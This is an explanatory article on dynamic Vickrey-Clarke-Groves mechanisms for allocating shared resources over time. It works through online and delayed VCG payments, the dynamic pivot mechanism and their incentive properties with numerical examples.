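# Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms: allocating a shared resource when future demand is uncertain

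## The problem: sharing a resource among agents who arrive over time

A dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a set of rules for allocating a scarce resource over time among agents who have private information about what the resource is worth to them and when they need it. An operator collects the agents' reports, decides who gets what in each period, and sets payments. Because agents come and go, the operator has to commit machine time, a network channel or an airline seat today without knowing who will ask for it tomorrow. The operator charges each agent the value that the others, including agents who have not arrived yet, are expected to lose because that agent is present. The charge is meant to make prompt and honest reporting each agent's best strategy.

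The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the one-shot VCG mechanism in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. It belongs to mechanism design, which Parkes (2008), in *Computational Mechanism Design*, describes as "inverse game theory". Mechanism designers start from the desired outcome and look for rules that lead self-interested people to it, whereas game theorists take the rules as given and predict behaviour. In the early 2000s, computer scientists and economists began extending VCG to agents who arrive over time.

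### The static mechanism

An agent's utility is the value it gets from the allocation minus what it pays. A user who values a machine hour at 10 and pays 4 for it has a utility of 6. As Parkes notes, this definition implies that agents have no budget limits and no aversion to risk, so they are indifferent between paying 5 for certain and an even chance of paying 0 or 10. An allocation is efficient when it yields the largest total value across all agents. Payments do not count toward that total because they only move money from agents to the operator.

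If the operator knew the agents' values, it could easily allocate a single item efficiently. But it has to ask for them, and Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* describes two obvious ways of asking that fail. If the item goes free to whoever reports the highest value, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays its own bid, everyone bids below its value by an amount that depends on guesses about the rivals. Vickrey's solution was to sell to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. An agent's bid then determines whether it buys but doesn't affect the price it faces, so an honest bid makes it buy exactly when the item is worth more to it than the price.

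The VCG mechanism extends this to any allocation problem. The operator picks the allocation $a$ with the largest total reported value and charges agent $i$

$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a),$$

where $v_j(b)$ is the value that agent $j$ reports for allocation $b$. In words: the most that the other agents could have had if $i$ had stayed away, minus what they get with $i$ there. Economists call this loss to the others agent $i$'s externality, and they call this way of setting the payment the Clarke pivot rule.

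An operator has two machine hours, and users A, B and C each want one hour, which they value at 10, 7 and 4 respectively. A and B get the hours, for a total value of 17. Each user pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the others get. B and C would get 7 + 4 = 11 without A but get only 7 with A, so A pays 4. A and C would get 10 + 4 = 14 without B but get only 10 with B, so B also pays 4. C displaces nobody and pays nothing. Each winner therefore pays C's value for an hour, and neither could have lowered that price by reporting a different value.

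To see why honesty pays in general, put the payment into agent $i$'s utility:

$$u_i = \Big[ v_i(a) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a) \Big] - \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b).$$

Agent $i$'s report cannot change the amount after the minus sign. The bracket holds the total value of the allocation, counting $i$'s true value and the others' reported ones. The operator maximises this total if $i$ reports honestly, so $i$ cannot increase it by lying. This argument holds whatever the others report, honestly or not, a property that will be hard to keep in the dynamic setting.

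By the same formula, an honest agent's net gain is the amount by which its presence raises the total, called its marginal contribution. For the user worth 10, this is 17 − 11 = 6, which equals its value minus its payment.

Two further properties matter to anyone who runs such a scheme. Ex post participation means no agent ends up worse off than if it had stayed away, however things turn out. No deficit means the operator never pays out more than it collects. Nisan proves that the static mechanism with the pivot rule has both properties whenever all values are zero or more. Without that condition, the operator can lose money. For example, if an owner who values an item at 3 sells it to a buyer who values it at 8, then under VCG payments the buyer pays 3 and the owner receives 8, so the operator must cover the difference of 5.

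### Agents who come and go

An agent's type is its private information. In the basic dynamic model of *Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007), the type has three parts: an arrival period, a departure period and a value. An agent of type (1, 2, 100) arrives in period 1, leaves after period 2, and values one unit of the resource at 100 if it gets the unit in either period, and at nothing outside that window. The value can be more complicated than a single number. *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, by Parkes and Singh, describes a coffee house with a few WiFi channels and a customer who values any ten-minute connection in the next half hour at 50 cents. Other agents may want either of two items but not both, or want one item only if they also get a second.

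These types are static, meaning that the agent knows its whole type on arrival, even though the operator does not. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) surveys a different strand of the literature, which deals mainly with dynamic types. An agent's value then changes as it learns or as its needs shift, often depending on what the operator has allocated to it so far. For example, a customer who tries a service for a month learns more about what it is worth to them.

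An agent may lie about its value, and it may also lie about time. The models usually allow it to report late, since anyone can wait before speaking up, but not to report an arrival earlier than the true one. Parkes justifies this by what arrival means: it is the first moment at which the agent knows its type, or knows that the mechanism exists at all. Before then it has nothing to report. (Whether an agent can overstate how long it will stay depends more on the setting.)

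The restriction on early reports affects which prices the operator can use. In a two-period example from Parkes, an agent present in both periods can buy a unit for 20, while an agent present in only one must pay 30. An agent who arrives in period 2 with a value of 28 therefore does not buy one. If that agent could claim to have arrived in period 1, it would get the unit for 20 and gain 8 by lying.

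### Why repeating a good auction fails

The natural first attempt at a dynamic mechanism is to hold a second-price auction in every period. Parkes shows why this does not work with the customers of an ice-cream seller called Jane. She can make one cone an hour, and a cone that nobody buys melts. Buyer 1 has type (1, 2, 100), buyer 2 has type (1, 2, 80) and buyer 3, who turns up only in the second hour, has type (2, 2, 60). Buyers 2 and 3 are honest. Buyer 1 has a choice:

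| What buyer 1 does | First hour | Second hour | Buyer 1's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the truth, (1, 2, 100) | Buyer 1 pays 80 | Buyer 2 pays 60 | 20 |
| Reports a value of 61 | Buyer 2 pays 61 | Buyer 1 pays 60 | 40 |
| Waits an hour, then reports (2, 2, 80) | Buyer 2 pays 0 | Buyer 1 pays 60 | 40 |

Vickrey's logic still holds within each hour's auction, and no bidder can change the price they face there. But a patient buyer can choose which auction to win, and so which rivals to face. If every customer wanted a cone only in the hour they arrived, nobody would have that choice, and honest bidding would again be best.

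Buyer 1's lie is also risky. If buyer 3 had valued a cone at 90, both lies in the table would have left buyer 1 with no ice cream. So the repeated auction rewards customers for guessing next hour's demand, which is unreasonable to expect of people buying ice cream and even more so for computing time.

The price of 80 overstates the harm buyer 1 causes. Buyer 1 only makes buyer 2 wait an hour for a cone, while buyer 3 goes without one, a loss of 60. A static VCG mechanism given all three types would charge both winners 60, and Parkes describes a truthful auction that does the same. But buyer 3 has not arrived when Jane hands over the first cone, so to set the right price then, she would have to forecast the loss to a customer she has not yet seen.

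### The operator's problem with honesty taken for granted

Even if the operator knew every agent's type on arrival, it would still face a hard planning problem. Parkes and Singh formulate this problem as a Markov decision process, the standard model for making a sequence of choices under uncertainty.

The state $h$ is everything the operator knows that bears on its next choice: the types that agents have reported so far, the decisions it has already made, and outside events such as a change in supply. For Jane, a list of the customers now waiting is enough. In each state the operator chooses a decision $k$ from the feasible set $K(h)$, which yields a reward $R(h,k)$, the total value that all agents get from the decision. The next state is $h'$ with probability $P(h' \mid h,k)$. These probabilities reflect both the forecast of who will arrive and the decision's effect on what is left to allocate.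 The "Markov" in the name means that the current state must include everything from the past that helps predict what comes next.

A policy is a rule that specifies a decision for every possible state. The value function $V^*(h)$ is the largest expected total value that any policy can achieve from state $h$ onwards, and it satisfies

$$V^*(h) = \max_{k \in K(h)} \Big[ R(h,k) + \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h,k)\, V^*(h') \Big].$$

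The efficient policy chooses a decision that attains this maximum in every state. Giving someone the last free machine hour now raises $R(h,k)$, but it lowers the expected value of the states that follow, because nothing will be left for a later arrival. The equation measures both effects in the same units. If there is a fixed last period, the operator can solve the equation backwards, finding the best decision in each possible final state, then using the resulting values to find the best decision one period earlier, and so on to the start.

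Suppose an operator has one machine hour to give away, today or tomorrow. A user who values the hour at 6 is present today and leaves tonight. Tomorrow, a user who values it at 10 arrives with probability 0.7, and otherwise nobody comes. Serving today's user yields 6, while holding the hour until tomorrow yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The efficient policy therefore turns today's user away, even though the hour will go unused with probability 0.3. If the probability of an arrival tomorrow were below 0.6, the operator should serve today's user.

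The same equation handles uncertainty about agents who are already there. Bergemann and Välimäki consider a single object and two bidders. Bidder 1 values the object at $\theta_1$, somewhere between 0 and 1, and this never changes. Bidder 2 will find out next period whether the object is worth 1 or 0 to it, and for now knows only the probability $q$ that it is worth 1. The problem has no fixed end, so everyone discounts value that comes one period later by a common factor $\delta$, a number below 1. If the operator waits, it can give the object to bidder 2 after good news and to bidder 1 after bad news, which is worth $\delta[q + (1-q)\theta_1]$ today. Giving the object to bidder 1 at once is at least as good as waiting only if

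$$\theta_1 \ge \frac{\delta q}{1 - \delta + \delta q}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, the threshold is about 0.82. A bidder with a certain value of 0.7 has to wait, even though its rival's expected value is only 0.5, because the chance to learn more before an irrevocable decision has value.

Realistic problems have so many possible states that operators have to approximate, but the formulation is still in use. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) models the seller's problem as a Markov decision process and combines it with reinforcement learning for a seller who has to learn about the environment over time.

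The value function also gives conditions for participation and for avoiding a deficit. To ensure that agents take part willingly, Parkes and Singh require that a new arrival never lowers $V^*$. The coffee house meets this condition because the operator can ignore a customer with a low value. A group of robots sharing a floor may not, if a newcomer gets in the way of the rest. To avoid a deficit, they require that an arrival never makes the other agents better off in expectation. This holds when customers compete for channels, but it can fail when agents supply resources as well as use them, or when several agents must work together to get anything done. Even when it holds, it guarantees only that the operator does not lose money on average, so the operator could still lose money in some cases.

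### Three grades of honesty

In practice, the operator cannot observe agents' types, so it builds the state from their reports. A false report distorts every later decision that depends on it. Researchers distinguish three guarantees of honest reporting, which differ in what an agent must believe to rely on them.

A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if honest reporting is best for every agent, whatever the others report and whatever happens later. Agents therefore don't need beliefs about each other or about future demand to decide what to report. The static VCG mechanism meets this standard.

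Periodic ex post incentive compatibility means that in every period, honest reporting is best for an agent whatever the other agents' current types, as long as they and later arrivals report honestly and the operator's probabilities for future events are correct. The agent therefore has to trust the other agents and the forecast, but it does not have to guess how much its current rivals value the resource. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) presents a mechanism that satisfies this condition for every agent after every possible history.

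Under Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, honest reporting is best only on average over the other agents' types and future events. The agent must again believe that the others are honest and that the forecast is correct. It must also accept the operator's probabilities for the types of rivals whose reports it cannot see. In the standard definition, all of this is common knowledge, so everyone holds the same probabilities and knows that everyone else does too.

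In a one-shot sealed auction, it makes no difference whether the guarantee covers dishonest rivals. Any bid a liar might send could also come from an honest agent with a different value, so a report that is best against all honest rivals is best against all rivals. When agents arrive over time, this can fail, because later agents may see earlier bids and react to them. Parkes gives an example, which he calls crazy, in the truthful version of the ice-cream auction with all bids public. Buyer 3 bids 1,000 if buyer 1 has reported 100, and bids 60 otherwise. If buyer 1 honestly reports 100, buyer 3 will win in the second hour, so buyer 1 can get a cone only by beating buyer 2 in the first, and pays 80. By reporting 90, buyer 1 would have paid only 60. No honest customer bids as buyer 3 does, so honesty is still the best reply to honest rivals, but it is no longer a dominant strategy.

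Forecasts create a more serious obstacle, which arises even if no agent sees another's bid. In the static mechanism, the operator has all the reports before it decides, and it picks the best allocation for those reports whether or not they are true. An operator with a forecast is optimising for reports it has not yet received. Parkes and Singh point out that if later agents lie, the operator's model is incorrect and its policy is no longer the best one, so an agent who knows this can gain by telling a lie that moves the policy closer to the best one.

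In the example of the single machine hour, suppose that a user who gets the hour today pays after tomorrow's reports arrive, and that the payment is the value those reports show it displaced. A user who values the hour at 6 could get it by reporting 8. If the user trusts the forecast, it will not do this, because it would expect to pay 0.7 × 10 = 7 for something worth 6. Now suppose the user knows that anyone who arrives tomorrow will report a value of zero. If it reports honestly, it still gets nothing, because the operator relies on the forecast and keeps the hour for tomorrow. If it reports 8, it gets the hour, pays nothing and gains 6.

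Parkes adds that an agent whose beliefs differ from the operator's may also see an advantage in misreporting. This can happen even when every other agent is truthful. Suppose an hour is worth 6 to today's user, who puts the chance of a rival tomorrow at 0.3, while the operator puts it at 0.7. The user expects to pay 3 for the hour and will exaggerate its value to get it.

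## One payment per agent, based on the forecast at its arrival

### Charging a customer for the delay it causes

The idea of charging people for harm to customers who have not arrived yet is older than online mechanism design. Dolan (1978), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Priority Queuing Problems*, studied a shared service facility whose administrator wants to serve the users whose time is most valuable first, but only the users know what an hour of waiting costs them. Dolan started from a tax that economists had recently suggested for public goods and developed a mechanism he considered more efficient, in which a user who gets priority pays the extra cost of delay this imposes on everyone else.

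*To Queue or Not to Queue* (Hassin and Haviv, 2003) describes the setting in more detail. Customers differ only in the value of their time. A newcomer sees the length of the queue, the values declared by the waiting customers, and the work remaining on the job in service. It then declares its own value, which determines its place in line, and pays for the waiting it causes to past and future arrivals.

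Suppose every job takes an hour and two customers are waiting, whose time is worth 9 and 2 an hour. A newcomer whose time is worth 5 an hour goes between them if it declares this honestly. It pays 2 because it makes the last customer wait an extra hour. Declaring 10 would put it first, saving it an hour worth 5 but adding 9 to its payment. If it declared 1, it would go last and pay nothing, but it would wait an extra hour worth 5. Hassin and Haviv explain why honesty is best in general. A declaration only reorders the queue, so any time the newcomer saves is time that others lose. Overstating moves it ahead of people whose time is worth more than its own, so its payment rises by more than the value of the time it saves. If it understates, it falls behind people whose time is worth less, and its payment drops by less than the value of the extra time it waits.

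The charge also includes the expected cost of delaying future arrivals, based on a forecast. Suppose one more customer, whose time is worth 4 an hour, has a 0.5 probability of arriving during the first job, and nobody else will come before the queue clears. That customer would be served after the honest newcomer and so wait an hour longer. The expected cost of this delay is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the newcomer's charge rises from 2 to 4.

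Bergemann and Välimäki credit Dolan with an early contribution but call the mechanism static. In Dolan's mechanism, the private information is a single number, and the administrator decides only the order of service. The computer scientists who took up the problem in the early 2000s wanted a rule that would work for any sequence of decisions, even when agents might also lie about when they arrived.

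### Waiting until the end to send the bill

Friedman and Parkes (2002), in *Pricing WiFi at Starbucks*, asked how a café should share a few wireless channels among customers who come and go. In some versions of the problem, the operator needs no forecast. If it can disconnect and reconnect customers without losing any value, and each customer values every minute equally, it should always serve the customers with the highest values, whoever arrives later. Likewise, a web server whose users all lose the same amount from a given delay should always work on the request with the least processing left. In these cases the operator does as well as it could have with hindsight, and Friedman and Parkes show that VCG payments then make honesty a dominant strategy.

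This no longer works if the café has to keep a customer connected until they leave. Giving the last free channel to someone now may mean turning away a customer who values it more in ten minutes, so the operator has to consider how likely that is. Friedman and Parkes prove that honest reporting is still a Bayes-Nash equilibrium under VCG payments, provided that the operator always makes the choice with the highest expected total value. In a shorter version of the paper, Friedman and Parkes (2003) point out that an algorithm with the best possible worst-case guarantee would not be enough, because agents maximise their average gain and the operator's policy therefore has to be the best one on average too.

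Parkes and Singh later named this payment rule the delayed VCG mechanism. A hat marks anything that the agents report, and $\hat\theta$ is the full list of reported types. At the end of the last period, the operator charges agent $i$

$$p_i^{\text{delayed}} = \hat v_i - \Big[\, W(\hat\theta) - W(\hat\theta_{-i}) \Big].$$

Here $\hat v_i$ is the agent's reported value for what it received. $W(\hat\theta)$ is the total reported value that the efficient policy produced for everyone, and $W(\hat\theta_{-i})$ is the total the same policy would have produced if $i$ had never reported. The bracket is therefore the agent's marginal contribution as things actually turned out.

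To find $W(\hat\theta_{-i})$, the operator reruns its policy on the list of reports with agent $i$'s removed. The rerun uses no hindsight, so a decision made on Monday cannot depend on who actually arrives on Tuesday. Friedman and Parkes describe this as a "virtual world" that the operator maintains alongside the real one until the difference in value between the two becomes constant. The operator cannot bill agent $i$ before then.

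Suppose customers value their first minutes online more than later ones. The operator still needs no forecast to decide whom to serve, but it can't yet price the service. A customer who takes a channel delays someone else, and the loss from that delay depends on who arrives in the meantime. Friedman and Parkes note that customers may not learn what they owe until long after they have left the café.

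### Sending the bill from the forecast

An operator that has a forecast does not need to wait. Friedman and Parkes observed that it could compute the payment immediately from its estimates of the system's long-term value with and without the agent. Parkes and Singh developed this into the online VCG mechanism, which charges

$$p_i^{\text{online}} = \hat v_i - \Big[\, V^*(h) - V^*(h_{-i}) \Big],$$

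where $h$ is the state in the period when agent $i$ reports its arrival, and $h_{-i}$ is the same state with $i$'s report removed. The bracket is now the marginal contribution that the operator expects at that moment. It stays fixed from then on. The operator collects the payment once it has made every decision that affects the agent's value, which in the café could be the moment it assigns a channel. (Parkes, in the later version, collects it at the reported departure.)

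The online rule also takes less computation. For each agent, the operator computes only one additional number, the value of the arrival state without that agent. Under the delayed rule, it must work out every decision that would have been made without that agent.

An operator has one machine hour, which it can use today or tomorrow. A small job worth 6 can run only today. A large job worth 10 will arrive tomorrow with probability 0.5. Holding the hour for tomorrow has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the operator runs the small job.

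Under the online rule, the state is worth 6 with the small job and 5 without it. The job's marginal contribution is 1, and its owner pays 6 − 1 = 5. Under the delayed rule, the operator sets the payment tomorrow, after seeing whether the large job arrives. If it does, the hour would have produced 10 without the small job, so the owner pays 6 − (6 − 10) = 10. If nothing arrives, the hour would have gone unused without the small job, so the owner pays 6 − (6 − 0) = 0.

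| Owner of the small job | Large job arrives | Nothing arrives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays under online VCG | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pays under delayed VCG | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Net gain under online VCG | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Net gain under delayed VCG | −4 | 6 | 1 |

The owner cannot lower the price by changing its report, because the reported value appears twice in the formula and cancels. If it reports 9, the state is worth 9 with the job and 5 without it, so the payment is still 9 − (9 − 5) = 5.

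If the small job is worth only 4, the operator turns it away and holds the hour. When the large job then arrives, its owner pays nothing under either rule, although a static VCG mechanism that received both reports together would charge the owner 4. The large job's arrival displaces nobody, because the small job has already gone and the operator would have turned it away whether or not the large job came.

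The online payment can also be negative. Suppose that the job worth 4 can run on either day. The operator waits, runs the large job if it arrives, and otherwise runs this patient job. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 with the patient job and 5 without it, so its marginal contribution is 2. If the patient job runs, its owner pays 4 − 2 = 2. If the large job runs instead, the patient job's owner receives no value and pays 0 − 2 = −2, so the operator pays the owner 2. The owner gains 2 in either case. Under the delayed rule, the owner pays nothing and gains 4 if the job runs and 0 if it doesn't. The average payment is zero under both rules.

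### Why an honest report is best

Parkes and Singh prove the result for the delayed rule and then carry it over to the online one. Assume that the other agents are honest. Putting the delayed payment into agent $i$'s utility gives

$$u_i = \Big[\, v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat v_j \Big] - W(\hat\theta_{-i}),$$

where $v_i$ is the agent's true value for what it gets. As in the static mechanism, the agent cannot change the last term, and the bracket is the total value to everybody, with $i$ counted at its true value. Whatever the others gained before $i$ arrived is already settled, so the agent wants the operator to achieve the largest expected total from now on. A well-informed operator would want the same thing.

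Now suppose that some lie would raise the agent's expected utility. It could only do so by raising the expected total. But then the operator could have had that larger total without being lied to. It could adopt a new policy that follows the old one everywhere except when an agent of $i$'s true type arrives in this state, and that treats such an agent as if it had told the lie. The new policy would beat the efficient policy, which is impossible, because the efficient policy already has the highest expected total of all. So no such lie exists. (The new policy has to be able to copy the effect of a late report as well, so the operator must be free to postpone decisions.)

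If the small job is worth 4 and its owner reports 6, the operator runs it and gives up an expected 5 from waiting, so the expected total falls by 1. The owner pays 5 on average for a job worth 4, so the owner's expected loss is exactly the amount by which the false report lowers the total.

To extend the result to the online rule, Parkes and Singh need to show that the two payments agree on average for every report an agent might make. They use a property of Markov decision processes that they call value-consistency. News can raise or lower the sum of the value collected so far and the expected value still to come, but if the forecast is correct the average change is zero, because the forecast already averages over all the news that might arrive. For example, the machine hour held for tomorrow is worth 5 today because tomorrow it will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, which average to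 5.

Let $C$ be the value collected before agent $i$ reports. By value-consistency, $C + V^*(h)$ equals the expected final total with the agent, $W(\hat\theta)$. In the same way, $C + V^*(h_{-i})$ equals the expected final total without it, $W(\hat\theta_{-i})$. $C$ is the same in both worlds, since the agent had no influence on anything before it reported. Subtract one equation from the other and $C$ drops out:

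$$V^*(h) - V^*(h_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, W(\hat\theta) - W(\hat\theta_{-i}) \big].$$

The bracketed terms in the two payment rules therefore have the same expected value. Under both rules, the agent gets the same allocation and expects to pay the same amount, so any lie that doesn't benefit the agent under the delayed rule won't benefit it under the online rule either.

An agent can't, on average, exploit the online payment by delaying its report, even though the payment depends on the state in which it chooses to report. Waiting lowers $V^*(h)$, because the system has by then collected some of the value that was still to come. But Parkes and Singh show that $V^*(h_{-i})$ falls by the same amount on average, so the two effects cancel.

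### Where the forecast and the others' honesty come in

In their proof, Parkes and Singh assume less about agents who have already reported than about those still to come. They require honesty to be best for every possible set of earlier arrivals and average only over later ones, so an agent doesn't have to guess the types of the agents ahead of it. A lie by one of those earlier agents wouldn't invalidate the proof either, because they assume that types are independent draws from a known distribution. The operator makes the best plan for the reports it already has, including the false one, and agent $i$'s payment counts the other agents at their reported values.

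As the earlier examples showed, however, an agent may gain by lying if it expects later agents to lie or thinks the operator's probabilities are wrong.

Under the delayed rule, the forecast affects an agent only through the operator's choice of policy, while under the online rule it also affects the payment directly. Whether this makes the mechanism more or less robust depends on the agent.

The online rule is safer than the delayed rule for a job that must run today or never. The job's owner can take the hour for 5 or decline it, and nothing that happens tomorrow will change that price, so the owner cannot exploit private information about tomorrow. Under the delayed rule, the owner of a job worth 4 who knows that the large job is not coming could report 6, take the hour and pay nothing.

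The patient job reverses this. Suppose its owner reports some value $x$ below 10 instead of the true 4. The expected marginal contribution is then $0.5x$. The owner receives $0.5x$ if the large job takes the hour, and pays $0.5x$ if it does not. If the large job arrives with probability 0.5, the two cancel on average, and the owner does equally well with any such report. But an owner who puts the probability at 0.9 expects to receive 0.9 × 0.5x − 0.1 × 0.5x = 0.4x, which is 1.6 for an honest report of 4 and 3.6 for a report of 9. In effect the owner is betting against the operator's forecast, and its reported value sets the stake. An owner who is sure that the large job will not come does better to report a value close to zero. It still gets the hour and pays almost nothing, whereas an honest report would cost it 2. Under the delayed rule, this owner pays nothing whatever it reports below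 10, so it gains nothing by misreporting.

### Willing agents and a solvent operator

The payment formulas also show why Parkes and Singh need their two conditions, one for willing participation and one for avoiding a deficit.

An honest agent's expected gain is $V^*(h) - V^*(h_{-i})$ under both rules. Value-monotonicity, the condition that a new arrival never lowers $V^*$, means that this gain is never negative, so no honest agent can expect to lose by taking part. Under the online rule, the operator fixes this difference when the agent arrives, so an honest agent gains exactly that amount however the future turns out, and the mechanism has ex post participation. The delayed rule lacks this property, because an honest agent can still end up with a loss, like the owner who pays 10 to run a job worth 6.

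Value-monotonicity can fail in the earlier example of robots that share a floor. One robot is in a narrow corridor, on its way to make a delivery worth 10, when a second arrives with an errand worth 3. The second robot gets in the way wherever the operator sends it, and under the best available plan the first delivery is late and worth only 6. The total value drops from 10 to 9, so the second robot's marginal contribution is −1. Its owner pays 3 + 1 = 4 for an errand worth 3 and would have been better off not sending the robot.

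Parkes and Singh call the condition for avoiding a deficit no positive externalities. In symbols, it requires that in every state

$$V^*(h) - \mathbb{E}[v_i] \le V^*(h_{-i}).$$

The left side is what the other agents can expect with $i$ present, and the right side is what they can expect without it. Rearranging gives $\mathbb{E}[v_i] - [V^*(h) - V^*(h_{-i})] \ge 0$, whose left side is the agent's expected payment. The operator therefore doesn't lose money on any agent on average, although it can in a particular outcome, as when the large job arrives and the owner of the patient job receives 2.

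This condition fails when agents need each other. Suppose two robots arrive together and it takes both to move a crate. Their owners value having the crate moved at 6 and 7. If either robot is missing, the crate stays where it is, so each robot's marginal contribution is the full 13. The first owner's payment is 6 − 13 = −7 and the second's is 7 − 13 = −6. The operator pays out 13 in total because the rule credits each owner with the whole value of a job that takes both robots.

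Neither condition implies the other. The robots with the crate satisfy value-monotonicity, since each arrival adds value, and the robots in the corridor satisfy the no-positive-externalities condition, since the newcomer only does harm. When a problem meets both conditions, an honest agent's expected payment is between zero and the value it expects to receive.

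## A payment in every period: the dynamic pivot mechanism

### Why one report is not enough

The online VCG mechanism collects one report from each agent, on arrival. That is enough for static types, but an agent with a dynamic type later learns things that the operator also needs to know.

Two users want the same machine hour, which the operator can allocate today or tomorrow. User A values it at 6. User B values it at 10 if its data are usable and at 2 if they aren't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and B will find out tonight which is true. Allocating the hour today yields at most 6, while waiting yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 on average, because the operator can give the hour to A if B's data are unusable. But only B will know the outcome, so the operator has to ask B again tomorrow.

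The second report needs a payment of its own. If the operator had fixed B's payment today, B would report good news whatever it had learned, because an hour worth 2 is better than none. Under the online VCG formula, B would instead understate good news. The formula charges B its reported value minus an amount fixed at arrival, so B would save money by reporting 7 instead of 10. Charging B 6 tomorrow if it takes the hour solves both problems. That is A's loss, and B will want the hour at that price only if the news is good.

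In the dynamic pivot mechanism, Bergemann and Välimäki apply this idea to any sequence of decisions. Every agent reports its current type in every period and pays for the effect of that period's decision on the others.

### The model and the payment

A type $\theta_i$ now contains everything agent $i$ knows about its present and future values. It can be a probability, like B's chance of good news. In each period the operator makes a decision $k$, worth $v_i(k,\theta_i)$ to agent $i$ in that period. The agent's next type, $\theta_i'$, is random, with probabilities that depend only on its current type and the decision. Agents who have not arrived or have left have an inactive type, for which every decision is worth zero. Given the decisions, agents' types are independent, which excludes cases where today's arrivals help predict tomorrow's demand.

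Let $\theta$ be the list of all current types and $\theta_{-i}$ the same list without agent $i$'s. With discounting, the value function from the first section becomes

$$V^*(\theta) = \max_k \Big[ \sum_j v_j(k,\theta_j) + \delta\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\theta') \mid k\big] \Big].$$

$V^*(\theta_{-i})$ is the most the other agents could expect if the operator ignored agent $i$ from now on. As before, agent $i$'s marginal contribution is $M_i(\theta) = V^*(\theta) - V^*(\theta_{-i})$.

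Bergemann and Välimäki want an honest agent to expect exactly its marginal contribution, not only on arrival but from every later period onwards as well. They therefore divide $M_i$ into the part that belongs to the current period and the part still to come:

$$M_i(\theta) = m_i(\theta) + \delta\, \mathbb{E}\big[M_i(\theta') \mid k^*\big],$$

where $k^*$ is the efficient decision. They call $m_i$ the flow marginal contribution. Each period, the agent keeps $m_i$ and pays the rest of its value to the operator, so $p_i = v_i(k^*,\theta_i) - m_i(\theta)$. Let $k^*_{-i}$ be the decision that would be best for the others if $i$ were absent. Substituting for $m_i$ gives

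$$p_i(\theta) = \sum_{j \neq i} \big[ v_j(k^*_{-i},\theta_j) - v_j(k^*,\theta_j) \big] + \delta \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\theta'_{-i}) \mid k^*_{-i}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\theta'_{-i}) \mid k^*\big] \Big).$$

The sum is what the other agents lose in this period because the operator chooses $k^*$ instead of $k^*_{-i}$. The second part is what they lose in expected future value from the same choice. Both expectations in the second part exclude agent $i$ from future periods, so the agent pays in this period only for this period's decision. If its presence causes the others a loss again in a later period, it pays for that loss then.

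The operator doesn't have to promise anything beyond the current period's payments. The efficient policy is still the best plan when the next period comes, so an operator who cares about total value has no reason to abandon it. Bergemann and Välimäki contrast this operator with a revenue-maximising seller, whose best plan usually requires committing to it in advance.

### Jobs that pay only for delay

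Bergemann and Välimäki first apply the formula to a facility that can complete one job per period. Suppose three jobs are waiting, worth 10, 6 and 2 to their owners, and the discount factor is 0.9, so a job loses a tenth of its value with each period of delay. The efficient policy runs the jobs from most to least valuable.

When the job worth 10 runs in the first period, the others lose 6 in that period, because the operator would otherwise have run the job worth 6. But that job is still available next period. The two remaining jobs will then be worth 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8, whereas if the job worth 6 had run first, only the job worth 2 would be left. The second part of the formula is therefore 0.9 × (2 − 7.8) = −5.22, and the owner of the job worth 10 pays 6 − 5.22 = 0.78.

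| Value of the job | Period in which it runs | Payment in that period | Owner's net gain, discounted to period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.78 | 9.22 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.20 | 5.22 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.62 |

A one-off auction would charge the owner of the first job 6. That would be the right price if the losing jobs never ran, but here they only run a period later. The payment of 0.78 is a tenth of 7.8, the value the other two jobs would have had if they had not had to wait. In the second period, the owner of the job worth 6 pays a tenth of 2 for the same reason. The owner of a waiting job pays nothing, because its presence does not change which job runs. (If the owners competed in an ascending auction in every period, they would arrive at the same prices.)

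If one user delays a rival forever, the user's discounted payments add up to the rival's whole loss. Suppose one user has a new job worth 5 in every period, and a rival has a single job worth 4. The efficient policy always serves the first user, who pays 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 each period for making the rival wait another period. The discounted sum of these payments is 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4, which is what the rival loses by never being served.

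### Why no payment is negative

Grouping the terms differently gives

$$p_i(\theta) = V^*(\theta_{-i}) - \Big[ \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(k^*,\theta_j) + \delta\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\theta'_{-i}) \mid k^*\big] \Big].$$

The bracket is what the others can expect if the operator chooses $k^*$ now and afterwards does its best for them alone. $V^*(\theta_{-i})$ is what they can expect if the operator does its best for them from the start. Since the operator could still choose $k^*$ in the second case, the bracket is at most $V^*(\theta_{-i})$. The operator therefore never pays anyone in any period, whereas under the online VCG mechanism it sometimes has to.

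This argument requires that the operator can make the same decisions with or without the agent. The operator can do this if it owns the machine, but not if the agent supplies something the others need. Yoon's *Dynamic Mechanism Design: An Elementary Introduction* (2021) shows that when a seller and a buyer can trade in every period, the operator makes the same kind of loss on each trade as in the static example of an owner and a buyer.

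The same problem arises in a recent application. In *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026) design VCG payments for a retailer and its suppliers, who agree on weekly deliveries. They use the dynamic pivot mechanism to extend the design to a rolling six-week plan. They note that the payments in the one-shot version typically leave a deficit.

### Why honesty is best in every period

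Bergemann and Välimäki's proof only has to show that an agent can't gain by misreporting once and being honest from then on. If an agent plans several lies, it is honest after the last one, so it could replace that lie with the truth and do no worse. The same then applies to the lie before it, and so on back to the first. Discounting extends the argument to an endless series of lies, because lies in the distant future have almost no effect on the agent's payoff today.

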